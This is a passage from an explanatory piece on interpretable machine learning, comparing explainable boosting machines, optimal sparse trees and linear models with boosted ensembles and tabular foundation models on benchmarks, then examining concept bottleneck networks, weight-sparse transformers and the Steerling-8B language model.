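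That construction applies when the algorithm sees only a random sample of cases. A bank that wants to turn its ensemble into a tree can also run the ensemble on any applicant it invents. Koch and colleagues proved, with a different construction, that finding the smallest accurate tree is NP-hard even then. A year later, *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) extended this to finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest. Both results concern trees whose size grows with the number of features. An algorithm can check whether some eight-leaf tree matches the ensemble by trying them all, in a time that grows with roughly the seventh power of the number of yes-or-no features. But when the smallest matching tree grows with the number of features, no efficient method can guarantee a tree at most twice that size, or even ten times, for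 every ensemble, unless the same conjecture about computation fails. Gupta and colleagues proved a similar result for clustering: it is NP-hard to find a tree whose objective value is within a factor of about ½ ln k of the best tree's.

The hardness results concern guarantees for every possible data set, and real data are often easier. Rudin reports that current methods find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes even on large data sets, and can sometimes list all the good ones. The hardness results do affect how to interpret a failed search by a rule-of-thumb method such as CART, which may have missed an accurate small tree. Only a method that can prove it has found the best tree of a given size can show that the size limit reduces accuracy on the training data.

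## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up on data in tables?

On data in tables, such as the bank's loan records, the most accurate interpretable models have errors a few percent larger than those of boosted ensembles, the usual black-box choice until recently. Their errors are roughly 20% larger than those of the newest pretrained networks, and the errors of plain linear models are more than 40% larger than those of the same networks. These figures are rough averages from a public leaderboard in October 2026, and on some problems the difference is close to zero.

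Researchers who doubt the tradeoff often point to explainable boosting machines (a kind of GAM) and optimal sparse decision trees.

### Fitting an explainable boosting machine

Microsoft Research developed the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which adds a few pairwise terms to a GAM's one curve per feature:

F(x) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum runs over all the features, and the second runs over a short list of pairs of features. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, a fixed S-shaped function turns the score F(x) into a probability.

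The algorithm starts by giving every applicant the same average prediction. It then grows a very small tree that uses only age to predict the remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output, say 1%, to the model. It recalculates the errors, does the same with income, then with debts, and so on through the features. It may repeat this cycle thousands of times. The small steps prevent age, the first feature in the cycle, from absorbing effects it shares with other features, such as years in a job.

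The trees in an ordinary boosted ensemble can each split on several features, so nobody can separate the effect of age from the effects of the other features. In an EBM, each tree uses only one feature, so all the trees for age add up to one step-shaped curve. The bank can store that curve as a lookup table and discard the trees.

Curves alone can't handle the earlier case in which heavy debts are a bad sign for applicants with irregular incomes and a good sign for the rest. Averaged over everyone, debts have no effect, so the curve for debts is flat. The algorithm therefore looks for pairs of features that could reduce the error the curves leave. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) traces this selection of pairs to a measure called FAST, which came with the first GAMs to include pairwise terms. FAST cuts each feature in a pair at one point, making four boxes,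 and calculates how much error a separate constant in each box would remove. With 20 features there are 190 pairs to check. The algorithm keeps the best few pairs and fits a surface to each, which the bank can view as a heat map. In the debts example, the four boxes are the four groups of applicants, so a single pair removes the whole loss.

Every EBM prediction is an exact sum of visible contributions, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) presents as a main advantage over black boxes. But reading the whole model can still be a lot of work. A loan officer might have to study 20 curves and ten heat maps, and the effect of age may be spread across its own curve and several of the heat maps.

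### Searching for the best small tree

CART builds a tree from the top down, and at each step it picks the question that best separates the outcomes right away. In the debts example, this fails at the first step. Half of the applicants default whether their incomes are irregular or steady, so splitting on income doesn't help, and neither does splitting on debts. CART may stop there or choose an irrelevant question, even though a tree with four leaves would classify every applicant correctly.

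Methods for optimal sparse trees search over whole trees instead. The one that appears in the evidence below, Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees or GOSDT, minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the price of a leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases.

There are far too many possible trees to score one at a time, so the search rules them out in groups. Suppose the best tree so far misclassifies 18% of the past loans with six leaves, for a score of 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24. The search then reaches a partly built tree with nine finished leaves that already misclassify 16% of the loans. Further splits elsewhere in the tree can't remove those errors or reduce the number of leaves, so every tree that starts this way will score at least 0.25, and the search can discard them all. Different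 orders of questions can lead to the same group of applicants, so the search also stores the best subtree for each group and reuses it. When no candidates remain, the best tree found is provably the best possible by this formula.

The proof of optimality applies only to the training data, the chosen λ and the questions the tree can use. GOSDT works with yes-or-no features, so the analyst first has to turn a number such as income into questions like "is it above 30,000?". If the analyst leaves out a useful threshold, the optimal tree will not contain it.

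### GAMs against the black boxes of 2024

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used models on 20 tables, half with yes-or-no outcomes and half with numerical ones. Two of the common models, linear models and single decision trees, were interpretable. The other five were black boxes: random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost (two packages for boosted trees), a standard neural network, and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The team searched widely for good settings for each model and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

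That conclusion is only that accuracy doesn't always fall as interpretability rises, so a few tables on which a GAM matches the ensembles are enough to establish it. It doesn't cover how much accuracy a GAM loses on a typical table, and 20 tables would be a small sample for estimating that.

The comparison rated interpretability by six properties: additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity (whether a curve only rises or only falls) and whether a person can plot the model. An analyst can check all of these without involving any users, so they show that the GAMs have a readable form but don't measure how well people understand them. One of the models compared was IGANN, a GAM that fits its curves with neural networks, which team member Mathias Kraus had helped introduce. Kruschel and colleagues posted their preprint in September 2024, before most of the pretrained networks that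 now lead the rankings existed.

### Sixteen interpretable methods and no black box

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested a wider range of interpretable models on many more tables. They used 216 real data sets from a public collection, 137 for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for classification (here, predicting a yes-or-no outcome). They tested nine methods for regression and seven for classification, with four used for both. The twelve distinct methods include linear models, single trees, GOSDT, EBMs, IGANN and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data.

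For each table, they trained on half of the cases, chose settings on a quarter and tested on the remaining quarter, then repeated this with three other splits. They tried up to 50 combinations of settings for each method and limited the final fit to 300 seconds on one processor core. They limited ordinary trees to a depth of six because deeper ones would be too large to read.

In regression, the models fell into a stable ranking, with EBMs first; symbolic regression, IGANN and a penalised polynomial model second; and single trees and ordinary linear models third. When Billa and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks, they found no significant difference between EBMs and symbolic regression, so a short formula can do about as well as a set of curves. The order also depended on the data, mostly in predictable ways. Linear models did badly when the relationships were curved, and EBMs did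 worse when there were many features for each case. The top three stayed on top when the test cases came from a quarter of the outcome range that the training data had left out.

In classification, EBMs were slightly ahead and naive Bayes (which treats every feature as independent evidence) was clearly behind, but the others overlapped too much to rank. Dividing the tables by size, class balance or difficulty didn't produce a consistent order either. Billa and colleagues also trained a model to predict a table's difficulty from such characteristics. It explained 64% of the variation in difficulty in regression and 28% in classification.

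GOSDT's global search produced much smaller, more readable trees than ordinary methods, but they were slightly less accurate. This makes sense because its formula penalizes every leaf. The trees also took about a hundred times longer to train, and Billa and colleagues call this extra time an "interpretability tax". Comparing GOSDT with ordinary trees gives good evidence of this tax because both methods produce the same kind of model. IGANN's long training times are weaker evidence, since they partly reflect running neural networks without a graphics processor. In either case, a bank that refits its model once a month would hardly notice a few more minutes of computing time.

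None of the sixteen methods is a random forest, a boosted ensemble or a large neural network. A bank could therefore use the study to choose among interpretable models, but not to estimate what it would gain from a black box. The classification results may overlap because noise limits every model's accuracy, in which case a boosted ensemble would score about the same and there would be no tradeoff. They may also overlap because the interpretable models all miss the same complicated pattern, and then an ensemble would be far more accurate. First place in regression is just as hard to interpret without a black box for comparison, and regression is where EBMs are furthest behind boosted trees.

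### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a huge number of tables so that it can make predictions on a new table without further training. A bank, for example, could give the network records of past loans and their outcomes, along with a new applicant's record. The network would return a prediction for the applicant without changing its weights.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was pretrained only on artificial tables. To make each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, assigns a random function to each node, and picks some nodes as features and one as the outcome. It discards tables whose features carry too little information about the outcome. The first stage of pretraining takes 500,000 steps, each using 64 tables of 1,024 rows. The finished network has about 29 million weights. It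 is a black box because of its size and because it never produces a rule for the bank's data that anyone could inspect. Instead, it makes each prediction by processing the new record together with the past ones.

A flexible model trained on only a few thousand loans has a large estimation error, which is one theoretical reason to expect interpretable models to do well on small tables. Pretraining weakens this reason, because a pretrained network has already learned typical patterns from millions of other tables and so depends less on the bank's sample.

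### Elo and improvability

The best source for comparing these networks with interpretable models is TabArena, a leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, each with between 500 and 250,000 training cases. They removed duplicates, artificial data, tables that leaked the answer and tables that didn't represent a real prediction task, among others. Many models appear on the leaderboard three times: with default settings, with the best of about 200 settings, and as an average over several settings (labeled "tuned + ensembled"). Others, including most of the foundation models, appear only once.

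TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of data sets on which A has the lower error is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it at odds of ten to one, or on 91% of data sets. The scale has no natural zero, so Erickson and colleagues set the score of a random forest with default settings to 1,000.

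Elo counts wins and ignores their size. In one comparison of models that screen for heart disease using survey answers, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for an EBM, 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL, a tabular foundation model. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. Elo would still record a loss for the EBM, just as it would if the EBM had scored 0.60. If every data set looked like this one, TabICL could have an enormous Elo lead and be no more useful. TabICL was also much slower, taking 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, compared with 0.1 seconds for the EBM.

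TabArena's other measure, improvability, does take size into account. For each data set it is

(model's error − best model's error) / model's error

and the leaderboard reports the average. It is the percentage by which the error would fall if the analyst switched to whichever model did best on that table. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is one minus the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. In a comparison by Selbæk and Hammer, for instance, a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM had 0.900. Their errors are 0.083 and 0.100, so the GAM's improvability is 17%.

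This measure has its own drawbacks. It is relative, so a large percentage can correspond to a tiny difference when all the errors are small. It also compares each model with a winner that analysts could identify only after seeing the results, so even the best models have an improvability of several percent.

### Where the interpretable models stand

These are selected entries from the October 2026 leaderboard, which Cheng and colleagues reproduce in full. The foundation models use default settings, and the others are tuned and ensembled unless marked otherwise.

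| Model | Elo | Improvability, all 51 tables | 38 classification tables | 13 regression tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,476 | 15.1% | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 17.8% | 20.1% | 11.1% |
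| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| EBM, default settings | 1,192 | 22.2% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

The best EBM entry is 58th out of 99, although many of the entries above it repeat a model with different settings. According to the Elo ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of data sets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. If each model's improvability figure applied equally to every table, the EBM's error would be about 4% larger than LightGBM's and 20% larger than Kumo-Tabular's.

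*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* describes EBMs as comparable to "state-of-the-art black-box models like XGBoost and Random Forest", though neither of those is state of the art any more. The comparison is true of random forests, which the EBM beats overall, and nearly true of XGBoost, whose error is only 3% or 4% smaller.

EBMs are further behind boosted trees in regression, where their error is about 7% larger than CatBoost's, than in classification, where it is 3% or 4% larger than LightGBM's. So although EBMs ranked first for regression in Billa and colleagues' comparison, all the models compared there may have been well behind the best available ones. The leaderboard's regression estimate is imprecise, though, because it comes from only 13 tables.

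The tuned and ensembled EBM is also harder to read than a single one. An average of several GAMs is still a GAM when the outcome is a number, but the versions may use different pairs of features, so the combined model can have many more heat maps. With yes-or-no outcomes, averaging the predicted probabilities gives a result that is no longer an exact sum of curves. For a bank that wants one plain EBM, the default entry is more relevant, and its error is about 2% larger still. Even that entry averages eight copies fitted to different portions of the data.

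The leaderboard doesn't include single trees, whether from CART or GOSDT, so the evidence on them is indirect. Billa and colleagues found single trees less accurate than EBMs, especially in regression, and EBMs are less accurate than boosted trees.

### Linear models

Linear models give up far more accuracy. Their error is about 20% larger than the EBM's and 44% larger than Kumo-Tabular's (over 60% larger in regression). The EBM replaces fixed weights with curves and a few pairs of features. Measured by improvability, this closes about four fifths of the gap between linear models and LightGBM, an ordinary black box, but less than half of the gap between linear models and Kumo-Tabular. Comparing a black box only with linear regression therefore greatly overstates the tradeoff the bank has to accept.

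A simple model can achieve most of a complex model's improvement over guessing and still have a considerably larger error. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. Suppose that guessing has an AUC of 0.50, the simple model 0.89 and the complex one 0.92. The simple model achieves 0.39 of the complex model's 0.42 gain over guessing, or 93%. But its error, measured as the distance from a perfect AUC of 1, is 0.11 against 0.08, which is 38% larger.

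BeyondArena is a newer benchmark with 142 data sets, including ones that require a model to predict later cases from earlier ones or to handle groups it hasn't seen. In its classification results, which Cheng and colleagues also reproduce, the tuned and ensembled linear model has an Elo of 949 and a tuned random forest has 940, so the linear model wins slightly more often. Yet its improvability is worse, at 31.0% against 28.1%, which suggests that it tends to lose by more when it does lose. Kumo-Tabular leads with an Elo of 1,405 and an improvability of 9.7%. (These Elo ratings are not comparable with TabArena's, because BeyondArena gives the score of 1,000 to XGBoost with default settings.)

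None of BeyondArena's 41 methods is an EBM. This is unfortunate for banks, because they always use past loans to predict future ones and would want to know how well the best interpretable models predict in that setting.

### The gap since 2025

Elo ratings from different dates are not comparable either, because they depend on which other models are in the pool. But the October 2026 leaderboard rates old and new models on one scale. RealMLP now has the highest rating of the models that Erickson and colleagues included when they launched TabArena in 2025. The EBM's error is about 7% larger than RealMLP's and 20% larger than Kumo-Tabular's, so the gap between EBMs and the best black box has nearly tripled.

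Part of this gap already existed for small tables. In 2025 the foundation model TabPFNv2 could handle only tables with up to 10,000 training cases, and it beat the other models by a large margin on the 33 that qualified. Its overall rating doesn't show this because the leaderboard uses a default random forest's results wherever a model can't run. Even then, a bank with a few thousand loans might have gained noticeably from a foundation model.

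Boosted trees have fallen behind too. LightGBM's error is now about 15% larger than Kumo-Tabular's, so black boxes without pretraining share most of the EBM's disadvantage. For a bank that would otherwise use LightGBM, choosing an EBM still increases error by only a few percent.

The leaderboard doesn't measure how much of the foundation models' lead comes from patterns that a GAM can't represent. Cheng and colleagues found that training an earlier model on better artificial tables, without changing the network's design, raised its regression rating by 228 points because it learned more useful expectations about data. Some of the EBM's disadvantage may likewise be estimation error, which a better way of fitting the curves could reduce without making them harder to read.

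### Noisy, unprepared and shifting data

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their program removes tables with weak signal from pretraining, which may make their model worse on real data like that. If the argument from noise is right, simple models should do well on such data. The heart disease results fit that prediction, with CatBoost and TabICL only about 0.001 ahead of the EBM. A bank whose outcomes are similarly noisy might find an accuracy gap much smaller than TabArena's average, and can check by comparing an EBM and a foundation model on its own held-out loans.

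TabArena also uses each table as it is, without further work on the features. Erickson and colleagues point out that such work could change the ranking. Because the tables are fixed, the benchmark can't test Rudin's argument that readable models help analysts improve the data. Its results are therefore most relevant to analysts who would fit a model once and make no further changes.

New applicants may also differ from past ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues built a GAM with pairwise terms and smooth curves and tested it on 300 data sets, where it ranked in the top third, close to LightGBM and CatBoost. (Erickson and colleagues had kept only 39 of those 300 when they selected data sets for TabArena.) For 40 regression data sets, Dimitriadis and colleagues then removed a connected region from the middle of the data, trained on the rest and tested on the missing region. Accuracy fell less for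 the GAM than for LightGBM (p = 0.006), probably because a smooth curve continues across a gap in the data, while a tree's predictions stay flat until the next threshold.

A bank would face this kind of shift if it began lending to an age group it used to turn away. The experiment didn't cover shifts like a recession, which changes how income and debts relate to default, and it didn't include a foundation model. The GAM that did well has a surface for every pair of features, so a table with 20 features would require 190 surfaces, many more than a loan officer could be expected to read.

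## Can neural networks for images and text be built to be understood without losing capability?

Researchers have partly succeeded so far. They have built networks for images and text that expose some of their computation with a modest loss of capability. They have also built small networks in which a person can trace nearly every step of a simple task, but these need far more computing power than an ordinary network that predicts equally well. None of these designs lets a person follow a capable network's predictions all the way from input to output.

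Interpretable models for tabular data rely on features that already mean something, such as income. Individual pixels don't, so a scorecard with a line for each pixel would be unreadable however accurate it was. A network first has to turn the pixels into concepts people can name. The argument from noise doesn't help much either, since Rudin exempts images and language from it.

### Concept bottlenecks

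Suppose the bank wants a network to judge from photographs whether a house is sound enough to secure a mortgage. It could train a network to go straight from the photograph to the verdict, which would be a black box. Or it could add a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes the network predict through named concepts such as cracked walls and missing roof tiles. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. It has two stages:

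x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

The concept encoder φ turns the photograph x into a list c with one number per concept, and the task predictor ψ turns that list into the verdict y. In the original design ψ is linear, so it works like a points card with one line per concept. A surveyor could read the card and check whether the roof really has tiles missing. But the encoder is still an ordinary neural network, and nobody can follow how it gets from the photograph to the number for missing tiles.

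Training requires photographs that people have labelled with both the concepts and the verdict. It jointly reduces the concept loss, which measures how far φ(x) is from the concept labels, and the prediction loss, which measures how far ψ(φ(x)) is from the true verdict.

A short list of concepts reduces accuracy because the second stage can't use anything that isn't on the list. Ten yes-or-no concepts allow only 1,024 descriptions of a house, and the second stage must treat all houses with the same description alike. Suppose the list omits leaning walls, and one in five houses with no listed fault has a leaning wall. The second stage will be wrong about at least 20% of that group, although the photographs show the difference. The bottleneck has made a nearly noiseless problem noisy, because houses with identical descriptions now have different outcomes. A more complex second stage wouldn't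 help, since it still wouldn't receive the missing information.

In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment tax" for the drawbacks of tying a network's internal values to human concepts. These include the extra supervision, which for the bank means paying surveyors to label thousands of photographs.

### Information that bypasses the concepts

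Engineers can recover the lost accuracy by adding a side channel, so that the second stage becomes

y = f(c, z)

where z is a list of numbers without names that the network learns for itself. The network can now use z to report a leaning wall. But the surveyor who reads the concepts no longer knows how much of the verdict rests on them, and z could carry nearly all of it. Some designs add a training penalty that pushes the network to rely on c and to keep concept information out of z.

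Another approach gives each concept a vector instead of a single number. The vector for cracked walls can then record how long the cracks are and where they run, which helps the prediction. It can also record information unrelated to cracks.

Even a strict bottleneck with one number per concept can leak extra information. If the bank trains both stages together, the prediction loss rewards any way of getting useful information through. The encoder might learn to output 0.9 for missing tiles when the walls are straight and 0.7 when they lean. Both values mean "yes" to the surveyor, but the second stage can use the difference. The points card would still describe the calculation correctly, but the label "missing tiles" would be incomplete. Koh and colleagues prevented this by training the encoder separately and training the second stage on the true concept labels, so that it can't learn such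 a code. This also loses the accuracy that the leak provided.

### A mixture of readable formulas

The form of the second stage can cost accuracy too. A single points card fails on the earlier debts example, where the effect of heavy debts depends on whether the applicant's income is steady. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, replace the single formula with several, which they call experts. For each input, a selector chooses among them:

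p(y, c | x) = p(c | x) × Σₘ p(m | x) p(y | c, tₘ)

Here tₘ is the m-th formula and p(m | x) is the probability that the selector picks it. Two linear formulas would be enough for the debts example, one for each kind of income.

The designer can adjust the number of formulas and their form. In the linear version, each formula is a weighted sum of concepts. In the symbolic version, the user lists the operations they understand, such as addition and multiplication, and a search looks for short formulas using only those operations. Another user can choose different operations without retraining the encoder. De Santis and colleagues report that varying these choices let them match the accuracy of black boxes, and that algebraic formulas beat Boolean rules by up to 65% when there were many concepts.

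Adding experts eventually makes the model hard to read. For linear experts, the error bound shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/n), where M is the number of experts and n the number of concepts. With ten concepts, halving the bound takes 32 times as many experts. This is a worst case for smooth functions, but a nearly linear function needs few experts.

The selector also gives information a new way to bypass the concepts, because it takes the raw photograph as input. If there were two experts whose weights were all zero, one that always approved and one that always refused, the selector would be an ordinary black-box classifier, even though the bank could print and read both formulas. Real experts won't be this extreme, but De Santis and colleagues say an advantage of using several experts is that they can compensate for an incomplete set of concepts, which is possible only if the selector passes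 on information that the concepts lack. The choice among M experts carries at most log₂ M bits, so 16 experts let through at most four bits. This is better than an open side channel, but a bank that used this design would need to check what makes the selector switch experts, as well as read the formulas.

### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Concept bottlenecks leave the encoder opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the inside of the network readable without choosing any concepts in advance. They trained small language models on Python code to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The models are transformers, the standard design, in which each layer reads from and writes to a shared list of numbers called residual channels.

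Ordinary transformers are dense, meaning almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron connects to every channel. Researchers suspect that dense networks store more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for several unrelated concepts. If a neuron has only a few connections, the network has less opportunity to do this.

After each update, the training algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network and gradually keeps fewer weights. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. The algorithm also limits activations so that about one in four is non-zero at any point.

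A model with millions of non-zero weights is still too big to understand as a whole, so Gao and colleagues looked at one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a second algorithm looks for the smallest part of the model that can do it, called the circuit. The algorithm learns an on-off switch for every node (a neuron or a channel, for example), with the aim of reducing both errors and the number of active nodes. Nodes that are switched off are fixed at their average value from ordinary text, so they can't respond to the input.

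They measure interpretability by the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the tasks, where an edge is a non-zero weight connecting two nodes. They reason that a person has to understand each connection to understand the behaviour, and that a simple behaviour should need few connections in a readable model. Like the number of leaves in a decision tree, this measures complexity without testing whether anyone understands the result.

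Gao and colleagues therefore also worked through three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and the sign of another depends on whether the mark is single or double. At the end of the string, a later layer finds the position that the first neuron flagged and copies the second neuron's value.

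Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. When they tested this, the whole model made the error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count, because they used the circuit to make a testable prediction about the model's behaviour.

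### The cost of sparsity

Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss (the error in predicting tokens). The circuits alone were enough to perform their tasks, and performance collapsed when the team removed only the circuits.

When the total number of weights is fixed, forcing more of them to zero makes a network's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improves both, because the algorithm has more possible connections to choose from and each neuron uses fewer of them.

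The comparison at equal loss doesn't show how much compute the sparse model takes to train. Gao and colleagues describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the capability of the best dense models. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The largest current language models have many thousands of times more. To partly address these limits, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with small translators between the two at each layer. The sparse model then serves as an explanation model for the dense one, which again raises the problem of whether the explanation is faithful to the dense model.

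Circuits also leave out most of what their parts do. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a single weight has a describable role across all the text a model handles. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the token follows a speech verb". They then switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. To count as good, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and the opposite rule could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that applied everywhere would trivially pass the first test.

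By their strictest measure, which averages over ten samples of new text, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had such a rule. The best comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, where the rates were 9.6% and 1.5%. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a rule. Sparsity therefore makes a weight several times more likely to have a short description, but most of the non-zero weights still have none. These rules also describe only when a weight matters, so a person would still have to work out what it does in those cases.

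### Steerling-8B's three channels

Language models with named concepts have reached a much larger size. In February 2026, the San Francisco start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights (Çelebi, 2026). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on the model, followed in June. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which means it learns to fill in hidden tokens and can fill in several at once.

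Just before choosing a token, any transformer has reduced the text to a list of numbers, h. It compares h with a stored list W_y for each possible token y to give that token a score. Steerling inserts a concept module at this point, which writes h as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The known part k adds up directions for named concepts, each weighted by how strongly the module detects it. There are 33,732 named concepts, including investing and capital markets, and in the final model at most 32 are active at a time. The unknown part u does the same with 101,196 concepts that the model develops in training and that have no names. The residual ε is whatever is left. Because the scoring step is linear, the score of every token splits in the same way:

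score of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

This split is exact by definition, because ε is h minus the other two parts, and it would be just as exact if the named concepts were random directions. Guide Labs emphasises this exactness, contrasting it with the approximations that explanation models give. Because ε is defined this way, the scoring step in the finished model receives the same h it would have received without the module, so the module doesn't limit what the model can compute. In this respect Steerling is closer to a bottleneck with side channels than to a strict one.

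*Interpretability Without Tradeoffs* (Bağci, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for vision models that splits neurons that respond to several unrelated things into separate units and reroutes the connections so that the network's outputs stay identical. Because an exact rewriting can't reduce accuracy, the only open question about such a method is how much better people understand the network afterwards.

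In Steerling, any real constraint comes from training. One loss penalises the module for missing named concepts that are present in the text. A second trains the unknown part to reconstruct what the named concepts leave out, and a third discourages it from duplicating them. Training also randomly drops the residual so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

To limit leakage, the module uses the true concept labels in place of its own detections for part of the training. Guide Labs tested this on a smaller model. When the module kept using true labels half the time, the match between concepts and their names rose to about 3.7 out of 5. When it switched early to using only its own detections, the match stalled near 2.6. The model was equally capable in both cases, so benchmark scores would not have shown that the names were less accurate in the second.

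### Testing the names

Guide Labs built its list of concepts by having a language model tag millions of documents, grouping similar tags, and having a language model name each group. To check the names, it showed nine people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing their source. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people averaged 3.50, while names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

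This study supports the names as labels for groups of text, but it doesn't involve Steerling, since the typical words came from the training documents. To test whether the model's own concepts match the names, Guide Labs took the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most and asked a language model to rate how well they fit the name. The final average was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that some of the tokens are relevant and a significant number are off-topic.

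Another test is to add a concept's direction to the model and see whether the text changes accordingly. After the main training run, the text never changed this way for about a third of 72 sampled concepts. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to added directions, and the average score for expressing the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Text quality scored 1.06 out of 2. Before this extra training, asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality.

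### The share that passes through named concepts

Someone who reads Steerling's explanations would want to know how much of each prediction the named concepts account for. The published metric, concept contribution, doesn't answer this, because it puts named and unnamed concepts together:

( |k·W_y| + |u·W_y| ) / ( |k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y| )

The final model averages 0.876. The named share could therefore be anything from almost nothing to 87.6%.

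The metric also adds up the absolute sizes of contributions, ignoring whether they raise or lower a token's score. Suppose the named concepts raise the score by 2, the unnamed ones lower it by 2, and the residual raises it by 0.5. Concept contribution is then 4/4.5, or 89%, even though the named and unnamed concepts cancel out and the net score comes entirely from the residual.

The unnamed concepts may still be meaningful. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* compares named and unnamed concepts on a coherence score calculated from the model's own representations. Named concepts mostly score between 0.35 and 0.45 and unnamed ones between 0.20 and 0.30, with substantial overlap. A person could study an unnamed concept and name it, but there are three unnamed concepts for every named one, and naming them would be interpretation after training, which the design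 was meant to make unnecessary.

The evidence on the residual is mixed. When Guide Labs trained a smaller model without one, capability fell sharply. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, accuracy was about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its gain over guessing. But removing the residual from the trained Steerling has only a small effect on several benchmarks, according to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*. The residual may matter more while a model is learning than afterwards, but the two tests also differ in model size and training length. The first test is close to a direct measurement of how much a strict bottleneck would reduce capability, and the reduction is large even with over 100,000 unnamed concepts to help.

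### Does the cost grow with size?

Guide Labs concludes that its concept module adds a small, fixed offset to the cost of training, and that the cost doesn't grow with scale. To test this, it trained models with and without the module on several compute budgets. For each budget it tried four to six model sizes, giving smaller models more text so that the total computation stayed the same, and estimated the lowest loss. It then fitted

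lowest loss = a × C^α

where C is the amount of computation. For ordinary transformers, which predict tokens in order, α was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For diffusion models the reductions are about 11% and 15%.

Guide Labs attributes the steeper slope to the list of concepts being the same size in every model. The list takes up 89% of the weights in the smallest model, leaving little for anything else, but only 4% in Steerling. The small models with concepts therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with size look faster than it would otherwise be. This explanation is more likely than the literal reading of the fits, which is that models with concepts are catching up. The same distortion probably explains why the fits also predict a lower final loss with concepts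 than without, which would be a surprising benefit from a constraint.

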